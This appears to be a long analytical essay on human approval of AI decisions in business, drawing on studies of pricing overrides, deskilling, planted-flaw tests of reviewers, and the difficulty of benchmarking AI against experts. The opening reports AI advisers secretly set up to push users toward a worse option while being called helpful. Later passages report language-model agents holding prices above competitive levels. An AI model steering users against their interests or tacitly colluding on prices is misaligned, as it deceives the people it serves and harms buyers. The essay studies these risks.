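Human approval is most needed when an AI's aims conflict with the user's. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial of this situation, in which 233 people took AI advice on everyday financial and emotional problems. Some of the AI advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios, yet more than three quarters of the people they misled called them helpful. The participants were consumers choosing products such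 as fitness trackers, and a purchasing manager with a budget and a checklist might do better. But the result gives little reason to expect an approver to notice when a system is working against the firm.

### Whether approvers keep the skill to judge

An approver can catch an AI's mistakes only if she can still do the task reasonably well herself. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent on a data-science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. The experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work, and they finished less of the test.

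Routine use of AI may erode that expertise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths but still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

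Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, although the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This observational study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients to periods with or without AI, so other changes may explain some or all of the drop. The patients who had unaided examinations after AI arrived may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention because they had grown used to AI assistance. The figures don't show that patients fared worse overall, since many now had examinations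 with AI.

For a firm that relies on human approval, though, lost attention is about as bad as lost skill. An approver has to catch what the AI missed, which is the unaided task on which these doctors did worse. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of managers who approve prices or dismissals. A cautious firm could have its managers handle some cases entirely without AI, which would keep them in practice and show whether their results were slipping.

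### Planting flaws to test the approver

A firm can measure directly whether its approvers catch mistakes. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose a test for companies that let AI agents do AI research. Each company would list the decisions that only people may authorise, such as releasing a model. It would then slip deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and report how many of the flawed ones the human approvers rejected.

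Other industries already test people on cases whose correct answers are known. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens that airport staff watch, and counts how many they spot. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety group Apollo Research say the group has run similar tests on the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

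Suppose the pump firm plants 40 flawed quotes among several thousand real ones, and its manager rejects 30 of them. Her measured detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86% by Wilson's method. If the firm's policy requires her to catch 80% of flaws, the result doesn't show whether she meets it, because the interval includes 80%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 160 planted quotes.

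The firm must also count the sound quotes she rejects, because a manager who rejected three in four quotes at random would catch 75% of the flawed ones too. If she rejects only 5% of the sound quotes, she is clearly telling good from bad. If 2% of real quotes are flawed and she catches 75% of them, her review cuts the number of flawed quotes sent out from 200 in every 10,000 to 50.

That last step assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to spot as the real ones. A missing digit is easier to see than a price that ignores a rumour about the customer's finances. The firm could base its planted flaws on mistakes that have already cost it money, and have someone other than the manager or the AI supplier write them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even then such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The firm also has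 to intercept any planted flaw the reviewer misses, because a fake dismissal letter that reached a real employee would do the harm that the approval was supposed to prevent.

This method cannot test two kinds of decision. The first is the rare decision. A board that considers two acquisitions a year would need 20 years to see 40 planted flaws, even if every proposal were a fake. Directors can practise on invented cases, but they would know that nothing was at stake.

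The other case is a judgement call with no wrong answer, as in the analysts' trial. Here the firm could use the coin flip again, having the AI propose $450 or $470 at random on orders where both prices are reasonable. If the manager's final prices average $452 after the lower proposal and $467 after the higher one, $15 of the $20 difference remains after her review, so the AI is largely deciding where in that range the price falls.

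### What imperfect approval still achieves

People who favour required approval can reply that it is useful even if approvers miss many errors and are no better than the AI, because it slows decisions down. If the pump firm's AI develops a fault overnight and the manager can approve only 60 quotes a day, at most 60 bad quotes go out the next day, whereas an unattended system might send thousands. Approval also establishes who is responsible, since a customer or a dismissed worker can find out who signed.

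The firm could slow the AI and assign responsibility without requiring a signature, though. A daily cap on quotes or a 24-hour wait would slow the AI, often more reliably than a signature, because a manager who approves prices in batches, as some do at Zalando, can let hundreds through at once. Naming one person to answer for the system would assign responsibility. Requiring a signature adds something to these measures only if the person signing might refuse.

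It can also put responsibility in the wrong place. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests a condition that would help prevent this, that someone can trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. Legal tests of "meaningful" involvement have a similar aim.

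For AI agents that take hundreds of steps in a task, approving each one is impractical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in when needed. The data are mostly about software and can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

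Stepping in works for code because a programmer can usually undo a bad change. It is a poor substitute for approval when no one can see a mistake until a contract has been signed or an employee has received a dismissal letter.

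## Field studies of managers and algorithms setting prices

A firm can reverse a price more easily than a dismissal, and it usually learns within weeks how well the price worked. Companies can therefore let managers override an algorithm on some products, block overrides on others and compare the profits. As a result, pricing has better field evidence than other management decisions on whether giving a human the final say raises profits.

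### Blocking managers' overrides at Zalando

The largest trials took place at the European online fashion retailer Zalando. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

Each week, Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. It forecasts demand at 15 discount levels, then calculates which discounts should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Zalando steers the algorithm by setting targets for revenue, profit and average discount in each country (Gouttes, 2024, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*).

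The algorithm's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. Each category manager follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and can propose a lower price but not a higher one. Managers may know about a trend before it appears in the sales data, but they propose the same discount in every country because they have too many products and markets to price each one separately.

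A pricing manager in each country then approves or rejects the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. This manager checks only whether the overall discount level suits the country's targets, so nobody reviews the category manager's individual prices. Overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and accounted for 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

Huelden and colleagues used the company's forecasts to tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. They predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. When an override ranks low, the manager would have to know something very valuable to make up for the predicted loss.

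To limit the risk, the first experiment included only the worse half of the overrides. It covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers sorted the products into groups of similar items and blocked overrides in a random half of the groups, without telling the category managers. Blocking overrides raised prices by about a third and cut revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%.

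That last figure is less dramatic than it looks. It is the change in profit divided by the size of the profit or loss that the products would have made with the overrides in place. A rise of 237% would turn a €100 loss into a €137 profit, or a €100 profit into a €337 profit. Huelden and colleagues don't publish the amounts in euros, but some of the products would have made a profit and others a loss. These partly cancelled out, which made the base for the percentage smaller. The trial was also too short to show what Zalando later earned from the clothes it hadn't sold.

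The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every price override. Blocking overrides had no statistically significant effect on revenue or profit across all these products, but managers had not tried to override most of the prices. The table shows the effects on the products whose prices they did try to override.

| Overrides blocked | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
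|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: worse half only | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (may be chance) |
| Second trial: effect on worse half | −27% | −21% | +11% (may be chance) |
| Second trial: effect on better half | −50% | −51% | −32% |

A complete ban on overrides would therefore probably not have raised Zalando's profit, and it would have blocked the better half of the managers' decisions. Overridden products bring in only about 7% of Zalando's profit, though, so even losing 13% of that would cost the company less than 1% of its total profit.

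The two trials give very different estimates of how much harm the worse overrides do. In the second, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of blocking them runs from a 9% loss to a 30% gain, far below the first trial's 237% gain. The overrides in the first trial were about twice as deep, which may explain part of the difference. Another firm should not expect a gain like the first trial's. But the ranking identified the more harmful overrides in both trials, and that finding is more useful than either trial's average effect.

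A firm could use such a ranking to block only the worst overrides. This reverses the roles in human approval, because the manager proposes a price and a forecast determines whether it takes effect. The first trial in effect tested this filter without the managers' knowledge. Managers who knew about it might propose different prices or stop proposing any.

### Price guardrails

Zalando also limits how much its algorithm can change a price from one week to the next and how large a discount it can set. These limits matter most when the forecast is uncertain, for instance at a price the firm has never charged. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes pricing errors made by software that automatically tracked competitors' prices. One textbook was listed for $23 million. Thousands of other products were listed for a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000.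 A price floor and ceiling would have prevented both errors.

Guardrails can also rule out the best price. Managers can override the algorithm with prices outside its guardrails, and Huelden and colleagues think this is why some overrides did so well. In those cases, the forecast also showed that a price outside the limits would earn more. If so, some of the apparent value of human knowledge came from managers being allowed to set prices that the algorithm could not. Zalando could test this by letting the algorithm cross its guardrails on a random sample of products where the forecast favours doing so.

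A guardrail can also change with market prices. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) analyses a rule that matches a competitor's price. The rule improves on the algorithm's price as long as the competitor's price isn't far below the price at which the market would settle. Matching would also copy a competitor's mistake, so a firm would still want a minimum price.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) reports that some suppliers of pricing software offer bounded delegation as a standard product, in which a person needs to approve only prices outside a target range.

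### Giving managers a range

A Chinese pharmacy chain put limits on managers instead. Its headquarters normally set every price with statistical tools, but from September to December 2018 it let the managers of ten stores price 48 non-prescription drugs, within a minimum and maximum for each. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* compares these drugs with similar ones that headquarters still priced in the same stores.

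The managers earned commission on their stores' revenue, so they had reason to choose well. They made little use of their new authority for two months, then raised prices by an average of 5.7%, mostly on the more expensive drugs. Sales fell by 7.5%, and revenue fell as a result.

Iris Wang, one of the researchers, explains in Gies College of Business' *Discretionary pricing can lead to reduced revenue* (2024) that a manager immediately sees the extra margin from a higher price but can't easily see how many customers it will put off. Laboratory experiments supported this, as people raised prices less when the screen showed demand information directly than when they had to click to see it.

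The losses were concentrated among less experienced managers and in stores with few competitors nearby. Experienced managers didn't lose significant revenue. There are no reports that they gained any either, even though their knowledge of the local market was supposed to be an advantage.

These results concern revenue, which the managers' commission rewarded, but the managers may not have reduced profit. Taken at face value, the average changes in price and sales would cut revenue by about 2% but raise gross profit on any drug that cost the chain more than about 30% of its selling price.

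Kesavan and Kushwaha's 2020 field experiment at a car-parts retailer often appears alongside these studies, but it concerned stock rather than prices. Managers could overrule a system's decisions about which items to stop selling. Their overrides reduced profit overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. A possible explanation is that past sales are a poor guide to a growing product's future sales, and managers have other information about it.

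### Copying a salesperson's own decisions

The closest real case to the pump firm is an American aluminium retailer that cuts metal to order. It has no price list, so its salespeople set a price for each quote. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled each of its 17 salespeople separately, using about 140,000 past pricing decisions.

Each model predicts the profit margin that a particular salesperson would choose. The margin is the price minus the cost, divided by the price, so metal that costs $1.40 a pound and sells for $2.60 has a margin of 46%. The model estimates how much weight the salesperson has given to each recorded fact, such as the size of the order, the market price of aluminium and how often the customer buys. Models of this kind explained about two thirds of the variation in margins.

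Psychologists call this method judgmental bootstrapping. The model gets no data on which quotes customers accepted, so it can only repeat the salesperson's usual prices and cannot find better ones.

A model that copies the salespeople can outperform them because people are inconsistent. After customers had accepted many quotes in a day, for instance, the salespeople tended to charge lower margins. The model applies the same rule every day, but it lacks information from phone calls, such as a customer saying that the order is urgent.

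The field experiment lasted eight business days and covered 2,075 quotes, many of them for several items. A salesperson first entered a price. For a random 60% of quotes, an email then showed the price suggested by that salesperson's model. The salesperson could accept, change or ignore the suggested price. For the other quotes, a similar email showed only the original price, so both groups got the same reminder to reconsider.

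*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* reports that profit was 11% higher on quotes with a price recommendation, averaging $105.11 per item compared with $94.16 without one. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, not from higher profit on the quotes they accepted.

The true effect may be smaller than the trial measured. Salespeople moved their price in the model's direction for 19% of items when they saw its recommendation and for 14% when they didn't. If the recommendations helped only by prompting those extra changes, each change would have had to add about $200 to an average profit of $94. The recommendations may also have improved changes that salespeople would have made anyway. But the trial was short, and a profit difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the recommendations had no effect.

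The salespeople deferred much less than the analysts in the Claude Code trial. One difference is that the salespeople had committed to a price before they saw any advice. One of them expected to ignore the recommendation, having "already put a lot of thought into pricing the quote". Others said the tool might help their colleagues but that their own customers were different. The salespeople also followed the model less after a successful day, when their own pricing was most likely to drift.

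The company wouldn't let the models set prices alone, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated the results. They used past quotes to estimate how likely customers were to accept different prices, then calculated the expected profit on 11,621 later quotes. Using the models for every quote would have earned 4.9% more profit than the salespeople's prices. A single model that pooled information from all the salespeople would have earned 6.6% more.

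The best approach was a hybrid in which a second program assigned each quote to either the salesperson or the model, whichever it predicted would earn more. The hybrid gave 68% of quotes to the models and the rest to people, and would have earned 7.8% more than the salespeople alone. People did better on unusually small or large orders and on quotes with several items.

These gains depend on simulated customers behaving like past ones, and no one tested the hybrid on real orders. The study also left out orders weighing more than 8,000 pounds, which are often priced by managers or follow set rules. The results therefore can't show whether the company needed the limit it already had for its largest orders.

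### Good advice that managers don't use

Managers with the final say can also reject good recommendations. Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, developed an algorithm to choose price cuts in its end-of-season sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the algorithm raised revenue from the sales by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it more widely but left the final decision to the manager for each country. In the winter 2010 sales, managers accepted 61% of the algorithm's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% where franchisees ran them.

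Managers mostly departed from the algorithm by cutting prices further. The median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged that week, while the median choice was to cut it by about 20%. Although managers' pay depended on revenue, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found signs that they still followed an old rule of thumb of cutting the price of anything that might not sell out before the sales ended. They were more likely to depart from the advice when stock looked set to last longer, perhaps because unsold stock is easier to see than the revenue lost by selling it too cheaply.

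In 2011, Zara began showing managers a measure of their revenue, which made no clear difference to how often they accepted the algorithm's prices. In 2012, it added each manager's figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance rate then rose by about nine percentage points relative to that of managers of Zara's own stores. Everyone received the new display at once, so something else could have caused the rise. But if the display did cause it, a firm can't judge an algorithm by how often managers override it, because that also depends on how the screen presents the information.

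At hotels, the main problem was that managers were slow to update prices. Garcia and colleagues studied nine hotels, mostly in resorts, whose managers received price recommendations from an outside company. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days. When they did, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time.

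No hotel handed its prices over to the algorithm. Garcia and colleagues instead estimated what would happen if one did, using a model in which the ideal price change is

*x* + *y* + *z*

where the algorithm knows *x*, and the manager can work out *y* and *z* by spending time on them. The loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error. An algorithm that sets prices alone gets *x* right and misses the rest, so it removes the share of the loss that comes from *x*. That share ranged from 4% to 36% across the hotels. The existing arrangement removed only 1% to 2%, after counting the cost of the managers' time.

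In this model, managers can get information the algorithm lacks, but they do worse because they rarely use it. About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often. The percentages measure losses from mispricing, not total profit, and depend on the model's assumptions. If managers could adjust prices with much less effort, keeping them in charge could be better than delegating.

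The hotel study also suggests that requiring approval can distort the advice. Managers are more likely to act when the recommended change is large, so the supplier, which wants them to act, has a reason to exaggerate. Garcia and colleagues estimate that it did so by about 20%. When managers set a price by hand, they seem to have allowed for this, raising it by about 7% on average in response to a recommended rise of 10%. But when they copied the recommendation, the guest paid the exaggerated price.

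### What overrides teach the algorithm

Overrides also affect later prices, because the algorithm learns from how customers respond. If the pump firm's AI always quotes around $455, it collects no data on how many customers would pay $480. A manager who sometimes overrides it to quote $480 provides that data, even if she loses the sale.

CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a model of this effect by Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang. In their model, a manager and an algorithm together can do better than either alone, but only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's for the algorithm to learn from it, and isn't so biased that it does more harm than good. Early overrides help by improving what the algorithm learns, while later ones help most when they correct its errors.

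This supports letting managers override a new system freely, then setting stricter conditions on overrides once it has learned. It also means that a two-week trial like Zalando's may undervalue overrides, because it ends before the algorithm has benefited from them. But the pump firm could also teach its AI about demand without relying on anyone's hunches, by having it try a few random prices within its guardrails.

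The right to override may also make people more willing to use an algorithm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people delegated pricing more often when they could override the result. Managers at a firm that banned overrides might therefore resist using the system at all.

### Whether a blanket rule would have paid

A rule that only people may set prices would probably have cost most of these firms money. The aluminium retailer would have given up the simulated gain from automation, and Zara the extra revenue from its pilot. Zalando couldn't have followed it without changing its business. Gouttes describes about 900,000 articles in 25 countries, which could mean more than 22 million prices.

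A rule against all overrides also does badly. Zalando would have lost the profit from its managers' better decisions, and in the aluminium simulation full automation earned about 3% less than the hybrid. People helped most when an order was unusual or when they knew something that wasn't in the records. They did worse at routine pricing, where they were inconsistent, slow or too concerned with clearing stock.

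The best results came from deciding case by case who should set the price. People weren't very good at making that choice: the aluminium salespeople moved towards their model's price for only 19% of items, while the hybrid program would have given the models more than two thirds of quotes. The hybrid program and Zalando's ranking can also make mistakes, because both rely on forecasts that omit what only the manager knows. A firm could give each manager a small quota of overrides that no program can block, and increase it for those whose overrides make money.

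All these comparisons rate prices by what the firm earns. Zalando's managers probably lost it some profit by offering the same discount in every country, but a firm might consider equal treatment worth the lost profit. It would then have to make equal discounts a constraint on the algorithm, since an algorithm that maximises profit would otherwise set them only when they happened to be the most profitable. Salespeople who charge desperate customers more also do well on this measure, though those customers may object.

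Most of the systems in these studies are older and much narrower than today's language-model agents. Zara's algorithm dates from 2008, and the aluminium models are regressions on records from 2016 and 2017. They couldn't learn from a customer's email that an order was urgent, and that kind of knowledge gave people their advantage. An agent that handles the correspondence would have some of that information, so the share of quotes worth leaving to people may now be lower than 32%, though these studies can't show how well an agent would use that information.

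Some newer designs give a language model only part of the decision. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a system that multiplies three numbers: the local market rate, a language model's rating of the property against its neighbours, and an adjustment for each day's demand. If the market rate is $100, the rating 1.1 and the adjustment 1.2, the system recommends $132, and a person accepts that price or sets another. The model bases its rating on reviews and location, and updates it once a month. A mistake in the rating would affect every price that month, so the person might do better to check it carefully than to approve 30 nightly prices.

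## Why it is hard to test whether AI matches a firm's experts

Setting a case-by-case limit requires testing whether AI does the job as well as the people it would replace. Zalando could run such a test because it had hundreds of thousands of prices to randomise and saw the profit within two weeks. Most firms have much less data. Suppose the pump manufacturer sends 10,000 quotes a year. It knows which customers accepted, but rarely why, and it never learns what they would have done at another price.

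### No answer key

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the mid-twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 in 2000 and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. These comparisons worked because researchers could check the outcome whatever the expert said. If a counsellor predicts that a student will get poor grades, the student still takes the exams, and researchers can compare the results with both the counsellor's prediction and the formula's.

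A price, by contrast, affects the outcome that people use to judge it. Suppose the pump firm's manager quotes $100 for a seal kit that costs $80, and the customer accepts. The firm earns $20. AI would have quoted $108, which would have earned $28 if the customer had accepted and nothing otherwise. $108 was the better price if the customer had more than a 71% chance of accepting it, but the firm can't tell that chance from the sale because the customer only saw $100.

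The firm can still learn something from its old quotes if it assumes that anyone who accepts a price would also accept a lower one. The table shows what the firm would know about a $100 quote.

| Customer's response to $100 | If AI would have quoted $95 | If AI would have quoted $108 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | AI earns $5 less | Unknown |
| Rejected | Unknown | Neither earns anything |

In the two cases the firm can score, AI does no better than the manager. The firm can't score any of the cases in which AI might have earned more, so the overall score depends on what the tester assumes about the customers in those cases. The aluminium retailer's simulated gains from automation depended on such assumptions.

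Lenders and employers face a similar difficulty, which Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in 2017. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical on paper. An underwriter talks to them all, approves 600 and rejects 400 who seemed evasive about their debts. Of the 600, 5% default. Of the other 400, 20% would have defaulted if they had received loans. An AI that sees only the paperwork would approve all 1,000. Someone using the bank's records to predict the result would expect 5% of them to default, but 11% would.

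The missing outcomes can therefore make AI look better than it is, and can also hide good applicants whom people wrongly rejected. If a bank assigns applications to underwriters at random, it can learn from differences in how strict the underwriters are, because a lenient one lends to some people whom a strict one would have refused. But to learn about applicants whom every underwriter refuses, the bank would have to approve a few of them at random and accept the losses.

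Hiring decisions are even harder to test. A firm that hires 10 of 200 applicants doesn't see how the other 190 would have performed, and few firms would hire rejected applicants at random to find out. The manager who chose the 10 may also write their performance reviews, which could bias the reviews.

Even when a firm knows how a decision turned out, it may learn little about whether the decision was good. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests AI on choices whose results appear only much later, points out that a single outcome also depends on circumstances and on how well people carried out the decision. If the pump firm wins an order at $455 and then delivers late, the customer may leave for reasons unrelated to the price. To judge the price, the firm needs to compare cases that differ only in price.

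### Matching experts or beating them

Without an answer key, the easiest test is to measure how often AI agrees with the firm's experts, but this penalises any AI that is better than they are. Suppose a manager decides whether each customer should get a discount and is right 80% of the time. AI is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. The two will agree on 74% of customers. A program that copied her exactly would agree with her on every customer, even though it would be right only 80% of the time.

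How much that matters depends on how good the experts are. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A sales manager gets quick feedback when her prices are too high, because customers refuse them. She gets almost no feedback when they are too low, because customers simply accept them, so she could undercharge for twenty years without finding out.

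*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson's 1991 explanation that experts can go on believing in the rules they say they follow, even when those rules are wrong, if feedback is slow, rare or unclear. It also describes a 2005 experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the option a person had chosen for the other one. Only 26% of participants said they had noticed, and others gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A firm that asks its experts to write down why a quote was right, and then marks AI against those reasons, may be using explanations that people invented afterwards.

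Experts also disagree with each other. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had several underwriters price the same cases independently. Its executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average, as with quotes of $7,250 and $12,750. Whether an AI passes a test against an underwriter's prices could therefore depend on which underwriter the firm chooses.

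Researchers in AI safety agreed even less when they judged research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had four researchers score each group of proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Before the discussions, the estimated agreement between researchers on which of two proposals was better was 53%, close to a coin flip. It rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made after discussion and felt strongly about. Some disagreements were differences of opinion about whether a method would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The pump firm's managers could presumably clear up such misreadings by discussing their judgements too.

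To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only those strongly held, revised judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of those pairs. The filter makes the answers more trustworthy but removes the close calls, where a firm may most need good judgement. If the pump firm tested AI only on quotes where all its managers agreed, it would mostly be testing routine orders.

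Some work may have no single right answer. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) introduces a benchmark of legal judgement on the premise that legal work can be better or worse without being right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better.

A fairer version of the agreement test has several managers price the same enquiries without seeing each other's figures. If two managers typically differ by $18 a pump and AI typically differs from each of them by $17, AI is about as close to the managers as they are to each other. AI would then pass for one of the firm's managers, which may be all the firm wants when AI is much cheaper, but the test can't show that the managers were right.

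### Too few decisions

Suppose the firm can recognise a bad quote when it sees one. It then has to see enough of them. A common rule of thumb for comparing two error rates is

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the error rate, *d* is the difference the firm wants to detect, and *n* is the number of decisions it needs in each group, one decided by people and the other by AI. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d*, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

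The 16 comes from the standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical amount the gap varies by chance. The standard error is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and *d* must be about 2.8 times as large to meet both targets. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

In the earlier example of the delegation threshold, people erred in 5% of decisions and the firm could accept an AI that erred in up to 5.5%. To detect a half-point difference around a 5% error rate, the firm needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.005², or 30,400, decisions in each of two groups. At 10,000 quotes a year, the pump firm would need about six years to collect them. When each error cost $1 million, the acceptable difference was only 0.005 percentage points, which would require 304 million decisions per group.

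Large differences are much easier to find, because doubling *d* cuts the number of decisions needed to a quarter. If AI errs in 2% of quotes instead of 5%, about 840 quotes per group are enough, which the pump firm would have in two months. So a firm can often discover that AI is far better or far worse than its staff, but it will struggle when the two are close. The choice between them matters least for each decision in that case.

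Acquisitions are too rare for a test to detect even a large difference between AI and a firm's experts. Suppose half of a company's acquisitions fail and AI would cut that to a quarter. The formula gives 64 acquisitions per group, for a total of 128. A company that makes two a year would need 64 years to finish the test. It could pool its records with those of other companies, but they buy different businesses for different reasons. The people who chose an acquisition have also often left by the time anyone agrees that it failed.

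Published tests have the same weakness. With 92 pairs, each model's score in TASTE has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to rank the models. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of the score expected from guessing.

### Customers and rivals react later

A two-week trial would show whether customers accept AI's prices, but not whether they come back. If AI raises the price of pumps by 5%, a factory halfway through an installation will probably pay, which the trial would record as a success, and then ask other suppliers to quote for its next installation.

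Later reactions can reverse a result. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* describes a laboratory experiment in which 300 people played firms competing in pairs through five separate games. Some set prices themselves throughout. Others could hand a whole game over to an algorithm, or use it as an adviser they could override. The algorithm had learned to charge the most that buyers would pay, cut its price if the rival undercut it, and then return to the high price.

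In the first game, prices were highest among people who could delegate their pricing to the algorithm. By the fifth, prices in both groups with access to the algorithm were significantly lower than in the group without it. People had learned to undercut the algorithm or override its advice, and fewer of them were adopting it. The results of the first game alone would have suggested that delegation raises prices, although it eventually lowered them.

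Prices may instead rise once rivals also adopt AI. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the pump firm tests AI while its main rival still prices by hand, it may therefore learn little about the market in two years' time.

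In simulations, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that two simple learning programs could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both returned to the high price. Fish and colleagues later found that language models also set high prices when told only to maximise long-run profit.

Lee tested whether this happens when sellers use different models. Four firms each sold a similar product that cost $1 to make, and a language model set each firm's price for 200 rounds. The models saw everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds but couldn't communicate. Competing firms should charge about $1.33. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge $2.05 and earn about two and a half times as much. Any one firm could earn even more by cutting its price to $1.50 while the others stayed at $2.05, so keeping prices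 high required every firm to forgo that extra profit.

Lee measured the share of a monopoly's extra profit that each market captured. Markets where all four firms used Claude captured 79%, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Markets of four GPT models captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Gemini, which tended to set the highest stable price, earned less in mixed markets than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned down as far as possible, so the ranking may not apply to the models a firm would buy to set important prices.

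*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a firm sets up a model also affects whether prices stay high. Models that saw the full history of prices, including the rival's, and chose one price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and periodically chose a set of probabilities for different prices moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An auditor who checks only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

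People can produce the same result with simple tools. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had participants set automatic pricing rules on a dashboard like those online sellers use. Most of the features the researchers added to the dashboard, such as a warning about price wars or a ready-made rule for responding to a rival in kind, raised market prices. When language models set the rules instead, models with reasoning abilities charged substantially more than people, while models without them charged low prices.

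A rise in profit during a trial may therefore mean that AI found customers who were paying too little for what they got, or that it helped to weaken competition at the buyers' expense. Competition law generally treats high prices as collusion only if firms agreed on them, and how it applies to programs that reach such prices independently is unsettled. The pump firm should at least check where the profit came from. In the aluminium retailer's trial, it came from customers accepting more quotes, which is hard to explain by weaker competition. If the pump firm's gain came entirely from higher prices that its rivals soon matched, the firm should talk to a lawyer before extending the trial.

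### Averages hide rare failures

One bad quote can cancel a small average gain. Suppose AI earns the pump firm an extra $20 per quote, but once quotes $45 per pump instead of $450 on an order for 200 pumps that cost the firm $380 each. If the firm has to honour the price, it loses $67,000, which is the extra profit from 3,350 good quotes. A test of 1,000 quotes would probably miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 quotes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the firm would need to check about 30,000 quotes and find no such errors.

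AI can also fail at easy tasks while doing well at hard ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four that differed only in details such as names or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But their chance of answering all four questions in a set correctly on every one of four tries averaged 85.8%.

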